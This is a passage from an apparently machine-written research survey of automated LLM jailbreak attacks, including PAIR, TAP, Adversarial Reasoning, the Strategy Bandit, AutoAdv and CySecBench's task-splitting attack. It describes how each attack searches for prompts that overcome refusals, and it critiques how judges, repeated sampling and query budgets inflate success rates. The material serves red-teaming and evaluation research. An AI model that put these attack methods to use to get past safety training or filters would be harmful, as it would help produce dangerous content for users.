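The version without branching used more queries and still did far worse, which is good evidence that a tree uses queries better than a series of separate chains. Pruning clearly saved queries. Its effect on success is less certain, since the 12-point difference is only six requests. Pruning could plausibly help because off-topic prompts can otherwise get high scores and take up the ten places, pushing out prompts that still ask for the harmful content.

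### Adversarial Reasoning: giving the search a finer score

A judge's yes-or-no verdict provides little information when nearly every attempt fails. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) combined readable prompts with GCG's loss, which can show that one failed prompt came closer to success than another.

The search refines a set of instructions to the attacker model. In each round, the attacker model writes 16 prompts from the current instructions, and the program ranks them by loss on the target. A feedback model explains why the higher-ranked prompts did better. A refiner model uses eight such explanations to write eight new versions of the instructions. The program scores each version by the best prompt it produces, keeps up to 32 versions, and continues from the one with the best score. If all eight new versions are poor, it returns to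 an older one.

With 15 rounds, the attack sends 240 prompts to the target for each request. It also needs up to 1,920 additional loss calculations, so the query count doesn't measure all the computation involved.

The researchers tested 50 HarmBench requests with Mixtral as attacker, used HarmBench's classifier as judge, and checked the reported successes by hand. The attack succeeded on 60% of requests against Llama-2, compared with 48% for TAP and 34% for PAIR. Against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, the rates were 44%, 32% and 22%, respectively.

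Sabbaghi and colleagues' attack kept finding successes in later rounds, whereas PAIR found few. When they extended PAIR to 15 rounds on Llama-2, only two successes, or 11% of its total, came after the third round. For their own attack, 37% of successes came after the third round on Llama-2, and 57% on the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. They saw PAIR drift away from the original request after a few refusals, which TAP's pruning is meant to prevent.

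Each round adds 16 new attempts as well as feedback, so late successes do not prove that the feedback works. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers gave the feedback model the prompts in reverse order, so that the worst appeared to be the best. The success rate fell, which should not have happened if the gains came only from extra tries.

This design also helped a weak attacker model more than a strong one. Against Llama 3 8B, replacing Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna as the attacker reduced PAIR's success rate from 66% to 20% and TAP's from 76% to 18%, but reduced Adversarial Reasoning's only from 88% to 64%. Results for PAIR and TAP therefore depend heavily on the attacker model.

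Closed models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the loss, so the researchers ran the search on open models and sent the resulting prompts to the closed ones. Against GPT-4o, sending only the best prompt from a search on Llama-2 succeeded on 34% of requests, and sending every prompt from that search raised the rate to 94%. The higher rate counts a request as a success if any of up to 240 attempts worked, so much of the gain may come from the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's o1-preview, a search that averaged the loss over three open models reached 56%, while TAP reached 20%. Cygnet, a model with a strict safety filter, blocked the same attack on all but one of the 50 requests.

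### The Strategy Bandit: choosing what to revise

The Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit gets a finer score without access to the target's probabilities. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, used Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed answer options instead of writing a verdict. After each query, Jev estimates the probability that the target engaged with the harmful request, and rates how specific the answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack multiplies the two:

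$$m=P_{\text{engage}}\times S$$

An answer that sounds willing but contains nothing useful gets a low score. Jev also rates relevance and completeness in the same call.

Six search threads run in parallel, each starting with one of four general strategies. If a thread's score improves and the target has engaged, the attacker model works on the weaker of specificity and completeness. Otherwise, the thread switches to a strategy it has not tried. If it has tried them all and still isn't making progress, it restarts from the best conversation found by any thread. The search ends when *m* reaches 0.7 or the queries run out, and one prompt is then submitted for final grading.

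With a limit of ten queries, the attack had an average success rate of 89.8% in October 2026 across five open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On the same tests, TAP averaged 79.8% and PAIR 68.8%. HarmBench's classifier graded the answers, but the requests came from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, with 100 from each. The comparison is fairer than most because every method had the same attacker model and the same number of queries, and none used the final judge to guide its search.

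This result is weaker evidence about the effect of refinement than the method's name suggests. If the six threads take turns, the first six of the 10 queries are all first drafts, leaving four for revisions. With a budget of five queries, the attack already led the next-best method by 12 to 14 points on three of the open models. No thread would have revised its prompt by then, so that lead would have to come from the varied starting strategies and from Jev's choice of which prompt to submit. Raising the budget from 10 queries to 40 increased the average success rate on AdvBench only from 84.4% to 86.8%.

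More queries helped against Claude Haiku 5.5, a harder target, where the success rate rose from 14% with five queries to 31% with 40. TAP reached 25% with 40 queries. On the open models, raising the stopping score from 0.5 to 0.8 increased success from 83.2% to 90.6% but also raised the average number of queries from 6.7 to 13.0. A stopping score of 0.9 raised the average to 22.3 queries without increasing success further.

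### Learning from one request to the next

The attacks described so far mostly search for a jailbreak separately for each request. *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) instead uses one collection of starting prompts for the whole benchmark. At each step, the program picks a random request on which it has not yet jailbroken the model, and a starting prompt, favouring prompts that have worked on other requests. It then replaces some words with synonyms and sends the result.

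The attack takes little compute because it needs no attacker model once the starting prompts exist. Gohil reports that it succeeded 37% of the time against Llama-2 on HarmBench, used up to 94% fewer queries than earlier attacks, and succeeded four times as often as they did with the same number of queries.

Sharing information between requests changes what a success rate means. The requests are no longer independent tests, because a lucky early success affects many later attempts. The budget is also shared, so queries saved on easy requests go to hard ones. An attack with a fixed limit for each request cannot do that, even if its average number of queries is the same. A real attacker could share information this way only if they had more than one question.

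### CySecBench: refining the answer instead of the prompt

"Refinement" can also mean something other than searching for a better prompt. *CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) presents a benchmark of 12,662 cybersecurity requests and a two-stage attack. One model turns the harmful request into a set of harmless-looking tasks, and a separate instance of the model completes them. On AdvBench, this attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests against ChatGPT, 50.0% against Gemini and 0.96% against Claude. An attempt counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it the top score of 5.

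An enhanced version raised the ChatGPT figure by 26 points to 78.5%. It disguised some of the words in the request and passed the finished answer through a series of other language models to improve it. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the gain could come from either or both.

The second change makes an existing answer more detailed, which helps it earn a score of 5, but never revises the attack prompt in response to a refusal. Some of the harmful detail may therefore come from the models that rewrote the answer rather than from the target. The higher score is relevant to what an attacker could obtain from several models together, but it does not show that ChatGPT's refusals became easier to overcome.

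### Attacks within a conversation

In PAIR and TAP, only the attacker model has access to earlier attempts. In a multi-turn attack, the target also has the history, so the attacker model can build on a partial answer. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025) runs conversations of up to six turns. If the target refuses, the attacker model infers a likely reason and writes a follow-up. The program also varies the randomness of the attacker model's writing and records techniques that worked on earlier requests.

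The researchers tested AutoAdv on 100 requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench. Within six turns, it succeeded on 99% of them against Qwen3-235B, 95% against Llama 3.1 8B and 86% against GPT-4o-mini. They report a gain of up to 24% over a single turn, but six fresh attempts would probably have produced some of that gain too.

The scoring rule was also very lenient. GPT-4o-mini decided whether the answer was a refusal (*R* = 1) or not (*R* = 0), then rated how convincing (*C*) and how specific (*L*) it was, each from 1 to 5. An answer counted as a success if

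$$\frac{C+L+5(1-R)}{15}>0.5$$

An answer that is not a refusal passes unless it gets the lowest rating on both scales. Even a refusal passes if its two ratings add up to 8. AutoAdv's 95% is therefore close to a non-refusal rate and isn't comparable with results scored under CySecBench's 5-out-of-5 standard.

Reddy and colleagues removed each component of the attack in turn on Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate fell from 95% to 78% without the example jailbreaks written by people, to 89% without the record of past successes, and to 88% with the randomness fixed. With 100 requests, drops of six or seven points could be due to chance. Most clearly, the attacker model needed good examples to imitate, much as AutoDAN depends on its handwritten starting prompt.

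AutoAdv's attacker was Grok 3 Mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested how much of the surrounding program such a model needs. They gave four reasoning models a single set of instructions. Each model then planned and carried out its attacks without further help, in conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests.

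The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests, but this counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. The rate for a particular target can be far lower. The more important finding is that a capable attacker model can replace much of the search procedure in PAIR or TAP, which lowers the skill needed to run an attack.

### Why the same attack gets different scores

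When developers report a genuine harmful answer, they have shown that the target has a weakness and that their method can find it, whichever rival attacks they chose for comparison. Ranking the attacks is much harder, as the rows below show. All of them are for a single target, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2.

| Experimenters | Requests | Judge | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
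| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Any reasonable attempt to comply | 56% | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | No refusal phrase | 45% | 61% | – | – |
| Chao, Robey and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 2% | – | 4% | – |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 54% | – | 0% | 4% |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 50 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier and manual check | 32% | – | 34% | 48% |

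GCG's success rate ranges from 2% to 56% across experiments, and PAIR's from 0% to 34%. GCG scores much higher than PAIR in one experiment and slightly lower in two others. The experiments differ in several ways, including their requests, judges, system prompts and numbers of rounds, so the table doesn't show which differences caused the success rates to vary. The attacker model doesn't explain all of the variation, since PAIR used Mixtral both when it scored 4% and when it scored 34%.

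Developers of a new attack also have to run their rivals' code, and they usually know their own method much better. Sabbaghi and colleagues could not reproduce the results of AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN, because the attacker model did not produce the expected output with the official code. Mehrotra and colleagues copied GCG's figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it. Neither practice is improper, and both papers disclose it, but a baseline that runs badly or under different conditions can make a new attack look better than it is, a problem that equal budgets only partly solve.

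The target models also limit the conclusions. Attack papers were still using Llama-2, a 2023 model, in 2025. In October 2026, The Strategy Bandit tested only small open models and three closed models lighter than their developers' flagships: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 5.5. Even so, with ten queries on AdvBench, its average success rate fell from 84.4% on the open models to 54.3% on the closed ones, and was only 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5.

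## Studies of scoring: how the judge changes the result

The Llama-2 results above differ in too many other ways to show how much of the variation comes from the judge. Researchers can measure the judge's effect by scoring the same attacks with several judges, and can check a judge against human labels of the same answers.

### Refusal phrases, classifiers and rubrics

The oldest kind of judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If an answer contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. This keyword judge needs almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it can't tell a useful answer from nonsense. It can also miss a success, because a model may apologise and then help.

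A classifier judge is a model trained on labelled answers. HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the target's answer, then returns yes or no. A classifier's standard comes from its training labels, so two classifiers can score the same answers very differently.

A rubric judge is a general language model that follows written marking instructions. The best-known rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0). It then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

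$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Subtracting 2 from the sum of the specificity and convincingness ratings, then dividing by 8, gives a score between 0 and 1. A refusal always scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.625.

Researchers must also choose a threshold to turn these scores into a success rate. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses any score above 0 as its main criterion, so the ratings need to add up to only 3. AutoAdv's formula adds points for not refusing instead of multiplying a refusal's score by zero, so some refusals pass the threshold.

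Souly and colleagues wrote the rubric after trying to reproduce a paper that reported a 43% success rate in jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks reduce a model's capability as well as its refusals, and tested this with 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusals were not expected. They gave harmful requests to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. A judge that looks only for refusals will therefore overrate some of the attacks that degrade answers the most.

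### How well judges agree with people

Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 answers, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On average, the keyword judge scored answers 0.48 above the human ratings, HarmBench's classifier 0.013 above and the rubric 0.012 above. The keyword judge also did poorly at ranking attacks on GPT-3.5 by how well they worked. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the rubric's.

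*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six current judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the six need a general language model, and Mu gave those five the same one so that only their procedures differed. JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels most often, on 92% of the set that included refusals and 95% of the set that did not. The StrongREJECT rubric agreed on about 90% and 93%. The first set may have favoured JADES because its developers assembled it, but JADES also led on the second.

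A judge can classify most answers correctly and still count many failures as successes. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was correct on 85.5% of the set without refusals, yet more than a third of the answers it accepted were failures. Only 73 of that set's 330 answers were real successes, so even a modest error rate on the 257 failures produced many false successes.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report much higher error rates in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Their group of judge models flagged 37.9% of safe answers as violations and missed 16.4% of real ones. They had tuned it to miss few violations, which raises the number of false alarms. They also found answers to jailbreak prompts harder to judge than answers to plain requests, especially when the answer was in code or in the form of a story. Nine human reviewers agreed well on the final verdict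 for 40 answers (a reliability of 0.88), but less well on whether an answer treated the behaviour as acceptable (0.54) or gave practical help (0.63).

Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original attack papers. They attribute this partly to differing definitions of success, which can mean that the model did not refuse, made a real attempt to answer, or produced something that serves the harmful purpose.

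### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge changes the measured success rate of the same attacks. They ran eight attacks on the 50-request AdvBench subset against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. Their three judges were a list of refusal phrases, a classifier from Huang and colleagues' earlier paper, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives the average success rate over the three targets.

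| Attack | Answers generated per request | Keyword | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into four less common languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (repeated rephrasing) | Up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a story within a story) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1, after 250 search steps | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
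| AutoDAN | 1, after 100 search steps | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (five techniques) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack (20 examples of compliance) | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranked first under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. These answers neither refused nor helped, much like the Scots Gaelic answers that Souly and colleagues got from GPT-4.

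The two refinement attacks, PAIR and rewriting, also changed rank, from second and third under the keyword judge to sixth and fifth under the rubric. A researcher with only the keyword results would conclude that revising prompts works better than using a fixed template such as DeepInception, while one with only the rubric results would conclude the opposite.

No judge was consistently the strictest. DeepInception's success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric. The classifier may miss harmful content inside a story, or the rubric may count successes too readily, and only human labels could settle this. The in-context attack had a slightly higher success rate under the rubric than under the keyword judge, probably because some helpful answers contained a phrase from the refusal list.

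The three columns also differ in how they handle several answers to the same request. The keyword judge counted a request as a success if any answer lacked a refusal phrase, a separate scoring model picked one answer for the classifier, and the rubric column used the highest score its judge gave any answer. Qwen3-30B, the final rubric judge, had also guided PAIR's search and written the persuasion prompts, which may have helped the persuasion attack rank first. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy with this rubric, and the researchers ran the experiment only once. These limitations are unlikely to explain a fall from 96.0% to 2.7%, but they could easily explain the smaller gaps in the table.

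### Two attacks trade places

In their next experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept the rubric judge but changed the number and arrangement of attempts. In the main test on Vicuna, DeepInception had one answer per request and succeeded on 32%. Rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. The researchers then allowed DeepInception five answers and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and rewriting's fell to 16%.

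The change to DeepInception is fairly easy to interpret because the prompts stayed the same and only the number of sampled answers increased. If every request had been equally hard, five tries at a 32% success rate would have reached about 85%. The 66% result is consistent with some requests in the benchmark being much harder than others.

The rewriting attack may have done worse because it lost up to 20 of its 25 answers or because it lost four of its five starting points, and this design can't separate the two causes. Each revision depends on the one before, so a single search that starts badly may stay bad. Testing one search of 25 rounds, or five searches of one round each, would help separate these effects. The new limits equalize only the number of answers, since rewriting still needs extra calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals.

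### One hundred answers to an unchanged request

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, in its original wording and at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. In the main test, one attempt per request had produced no successes on this model under any judge. With 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric.

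The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. One author read the answers, estimated the true rate at about 42%, and largely agreed with the rubric about which answers were successes. The paper treats this estimate as informal because it depended on that author's judgement.

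The paper leaves open whether the extra successes show that safety training makes harmful answers rare without removing them, or whether sampling produces more incoherent answers that get past the judge. The manual reading supports the first explanation for a good share of the requests. The rubric rate could also be too low, because the scoring model chose the best candidate from each 100 answers and may have missed a real success.

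### How repeated attempts magnify judge errors

Suppose that a target never gives a harmful answer, and that the judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of its harmless ones. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* answers is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

The chance that a judge wrongly marks at least one answer as a success follows the formula for repeated attacks, with the judge's false-positive rate in place of the attack's success rate. With a 2% false-positive rate and 25 answers per request, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on about 40% of requests.

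Errors on the same request may well be correlated, though, because a judge that misclassifies one answer about a topic may misclassify the next for the same reason. The three judges in the table all have an average false-positive rate of 2%.

| How the judge's errors fall | 1 answer | 5 answers | 25 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on every request | 2% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
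| 20% error rate on a tenth of requests, none elsewhere | 2% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Always wrong on 2% of requests, never elsewhere | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Researchers therefore can't predict how many false successes a long attack will collect from the average error rate alone. Real judges probably fall between the first row and the last. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human labels, found that judges' accuracy varied considerably from request to request. It also found that when all the other judges had misjudged an answer, the remaining one usually did too. A panel of judges, such as the five-model panel in one test of frontier models, can therefore agree and still be wrong.

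The audit also shows that the problem can change how attacks rank. It used 100 HarmBench requests and four open models, and its attacks included PAIR, GCG and Best-of-N with up to 10,000 tries. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed. This doesn't overturn the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues read every answer their classifier flagged.

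The paper's title refers to its finding that four judges did little better than chance, but the sample was difficult. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The judges would probably do much better on a typical mix. But a repeated attack keeps trying until a judge flags an answer, so its measured success rate depends on how accurate the judge is on flagged answers.

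Some attack developers have had the same problem. Jenny and colleagues generated 32 answers per request, but their model judge accepted too many vague ones, so they left the final decision to people.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out general conditions for comparing success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker with certain resources gets a certain kind of answer to a request from a certain population. Two rates support a conclusion about which attack or model is better if these probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each experiment measures its probability accurately ("measurement validity").

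Huang and colleagues compared the best of 392 answers with a single answer, which is not a conceptually coherent comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. More data would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison fairer.

Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that extra attempts can easily make a jailbreak method look better than it is. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B with about 50 attempts per request, but had given the plain requests only one attempt each. The best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests, and many of the others on less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, at least one answer was judged a success for 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the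 two figures are not strictly comparable, but a result this close suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage came from having more tries.

In a related test with 100 requests, higher temperatures raised the success rate after 49 tries but hardly changed the average chance of success on a single try, which stayed near 20% at most settings. They made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from a probability close to zero, so more requests had some chance of success on each try.

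A jailbreak test can be invalid because some of its requests are not clearly harmful. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, one set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the study's ten requests about political activities against the policy they were meant to test. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

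The judge can also favour one model over another. If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes the judge accepts and *f* the share of failures it accepts, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In one of the paper's examples, attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. For the first model, the judge marks 76% of successful attacks (*t* = 0.76) and 16% of failed ones (*f* = 0.16) as successes. For the second, it marks 90% (*t* = 0.90) and 30% (*f* = 0.30). Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, and neither would standardising the benchmark, since both models could face identical requests and settings.

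The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack paper in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises their diagnosis as qualitative because it doesn't measure how weak the evidence is or identify when more data would help. The diagnosis is also limited in scope, as they acknowledge, and does not apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of harmful behaviour without measuring how common it is.

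### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the equation above to estimate the true rate from the measured rate *p*:

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *t* and *f* from answers that both people and the judge have labelled, and reporting a confidence interval. In the two-model example, the estimator corrects both 46% and 60% to the true 50%.

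It does so only if each model has its own error rates. Applying the second model's values to both would give 27% for the first and 50% for the second, a wider false gap than the uncorrected scores give. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in a test of scientific knowledge, where sharing one correction between two models made the more accurate one look worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler advises researchers to check whether *t* − *f* is similar for both models before sharing a correction, but warns that sharing can still mislead when it is. The example above shows this, since *t* − *f* is 0.6 for both models. Small values of *t* − *f* also cause trouble, because dividing by them magnifies any mistake in *p* or *f*.

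A judge's error rates on a sample labelled by people may not hold for a whole benchmark, as the MLCommons benchmark shows. Its judges classed 18.65% of all answers under attack as unsafe. If they had wrongly classed 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe throughout the benchmark, the measured rate could not be below 37.9%, and correcting for the judges' errors gives an impossible true rate of about −42%. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole. Maple and colleagues instead grade each model relative to a reference model, which removes some of the error that all models share but not the part that differs between them.

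When an attack makes many attempts, researchers need to know how often the whole search ends in a false success, as well as the judge's error rate on single answers. The most direct way to find out is to have people read the final answer the attack submits for each request, which is at most 100 answers on a benchmark of 100 requests. This removes most false successes, but it doesn't recover real successes that the judge missed during the search.

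*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If people would confirm 30% of flagged answers and the errors are independent, five flagged answers include at least one real success about 83% of the time. Correlated errors would lower that percentage. The paper also offers a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%, but the set leaves out requests that are hard to judge, so it doesn't test those harms.

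Nguyen and colleagues recommend running the unmodified requests with the same settings and number of answers as the attack, and reporting success at several budgets and across variants of an attack. They also advise using a different judge for the final score from the one that guided the search, as the Strategy Bandit's developers did. Keeping every prompt and answer would let a later team with a better judge rescore the attack without rerunning it.

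## Equal-budget experiments: refinement against asking again

To test whether feedback helps, a researcher can compare a refinement attack limited to ten queries with ten fresh first attempts by the same attacker model. Few attack papers include this comparison.

Reddy and colleagues report that AutoAdv succeeded on 86% of requests within five turns of a conversation but on only 35% with a single turn. They credit the gain to feedback from the target's earlier answers. But if every request were equally hard, at least one of five independent single-turn attempts would succeed about 88% of the time, or somewhat less often if difficulty varied. Those independent attempts would have to be run to determine how much of the 51-point gain came from feedback.

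According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), such a gain could come from better prompts, a better policy for deciding when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget. Some recent papers at least control for the budget. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) limits conversations to five turns and allows PAIR five queries. Tan and colleagues gave every attack ten queries when they compared the Strategy Bandit with TAP and PAIR.

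Equal budgets make these rankings fairer, but the attacks still differ in their starting prompts, strategies, scoring models and feedback. To isolate the effect of feedback, Tan and colleagues would have needed a version of the Strategy Bandit that chose its strategies without seeing any scores. They also took the ten queries from the start of longer searches, which may disadvantage an attack that explores widely before narrowing down.

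### Ten turns or ten first attempts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the missing equal-budget comparison between refinement and asking again in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The paper is mainly about probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect misuse. To look for weaknesses in a monitor for cyberattack requests, they built an automated attacker. On each turn, it rewrites a harmful request and is told whether the new version got past the monitor and whether the target gave a harmful answer. It can use this history on later turns.

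The researchers ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 cyberattack requests, with a different random seed each time and up to ten turns per run. An attempt counted as a success only if it got past the monitor and a judge model found the answer at least as harmful as the one a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. This standard guards against a common false success, in which rewriting the request makes it harmless.

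If *M* of the *N* = 20 runs on a request succeeded on their first turn, the researchers estimated the chance of at least one success in *T* independent first turns as

$$\hat P_{\text{indep}}=1-\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)^{T}$$

Summed over the 100 requests, the estimated success of repeating the first turn was higher than the observed success of refinement over *T* turns, for every *T* from two to ten.

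The team then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve programs, to find better instructions for the attacker model. First-turn success rose from 20% to 26%, but repetition still succeeded more often at every length.

Repetition can beat refinement with only two turns only if a second turn that follows a failure does worse, on average, than a fresh first turn on the same request. The failed attempt may keep the attacker model on a poor approach. PAIR's developers saw their attacker model get stuck repeating itself in long conversations. Kramár and colleagues note that their result doesn't contradict the PAIR paper, which never compared PAIR with repeated first attempts.

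In another variant, the attacker also received three randomly chosen attempts from other runs, including successful ones. Refinement then beat repetition by a negligible margin. If the shared attempts were on the same request, even this margin overstates refinement's advantage, because each run could draw on far more than *T* attempts, some of which had already succeeded. The researchers decided that sharing wasn't worth the extra complexity and computation, and used single-turn attacks for their main results.

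### Why the estimate favours refinement

The formula for independent repeats underestimates their success rate on average, so the true advantage of repetition was probably larger than measured. The formula is equivalent to drawing *T* of the 20 recorded runs with replacement, which can pick the same failed run several times, whereas real attempts would all be separate runs. If one run in 20 succeeded, ten draws with replacement would include it about 40% of the time, while ten different runs would include it 50% of the time.

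An unbiased estimate counts only sets of different runs:

$$1-\binom{N-M}{T}\bigg/\binom{N}{T}$$

The size of the bias depends on the request. Suppose each first turn has a 5% chance of success. At least one of ten independent attempts then succeeds about 40% of the time, but the researchers' formula, applied to 20 runs, gives an average of 34%. The observed success rate of refinement doesn't have this bias because it comes directly from the runs.

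Refinement may still help on the hardest requests, despite its lower total. Where none of the 20 first turns succeeded, the formula gives repetition a score of zero, so refinement can't score lower. Any successes it had on those requests were too few to offset its lower scores on others, but an attacker who cares about one very hard request might still gain from refining.

The experiment also covers only one attacker set-up, one kind of harm, and one target behind a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now well out of date. A stronger attacker model might learn more from its failures. AlphaEvolve had tuned the attacker's instructions for first-turn success, which gave repetition an advantage in that comparison, though not in the earlier one. The result is good evidence that refinement can waste queries, but it can't establish that refinement usually does.

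### What a more detailed signal might change

Results for Adversarial Reasoning seem to suggest the opposite. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that 37% of its successes on Llama-2 came after the third round, compared with 11% of PAIR's.

Repetition alone could produce a pattern like this. Adversarial Reasoning sends 16 prompts per round, or 48 in three rounds and 240 in 15, and it had succeeded on 60% of requests by the end. A hypothetical attack that used no feedback might also reach 60% after 240 prompts. If its failure rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, with an exponent of about 0.27, it would have reached 38% after 48 prompts, and about 37% of its successes would have come after the third round. The contrast with PAIR might therefore mean that PAIR's later prompts were worse than fresh attempts, as in the Google DeepMind test, rather than that Adversarial Reasoning's were better.

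Sabbaghi and colleagues came closer to an answer by testing misleading feedback. They reran the attack on ten requests that it had solved after more than one round. It solved five with the prompts in reverse order and four with them shuffled.

The shuffled version is nearly the right control, because it used the same number of prompts but removed the information in their order. However, the correct order was guaranteed to score ten out of ten, because the researchers had selected requests that the attack had already solved. Rerunning them in the correct order might also have produced some failures. The program still used the loss to choose which instructions to develop, so the test measures the value of the written feedback, not of the whole search.

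Over 100 rounds on ten requests, feedback generally made the attacker model more likely to write low-loss prompts than high-loss ones. The lowest loss found by the search fell until about the tenth round. Successful searches ended with a lower loss than failed ones, but they had also started with a lower one, so some of the difference reflects easier requests.

The loss ranks failed prompts much more finely than the yes-or-no verdicts that Kramár and colleagues' attacker received. This could explain why refinement might work here and not at Google DeepMind. Calculating the loss takes extra computing power, though, so a fair control would use the same amount of computing power for more first drafts.

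The Strategy Bandit also uses a graded signal. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with ten queries, Tan and colleagues replaced the attacker model Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna. The Strategy Bandit's success rate fell from 86% to 78%, PAIR's from 57% to 37%, and TAP's from 76% to 32%. Adversarial Reasoning also held up better than PAIR and TAP with a weak attacker model. Detailed feedback may partly compensate for a weak attacker model, but the Strategy Bandit also supplies ready-made strategies, which could have the same effect.

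### Counting computation instead of queries

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared attacks by how much computation they use, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Processing *L* tokens with a model of *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations, so they could estimate how much computation each step of an attack uses.

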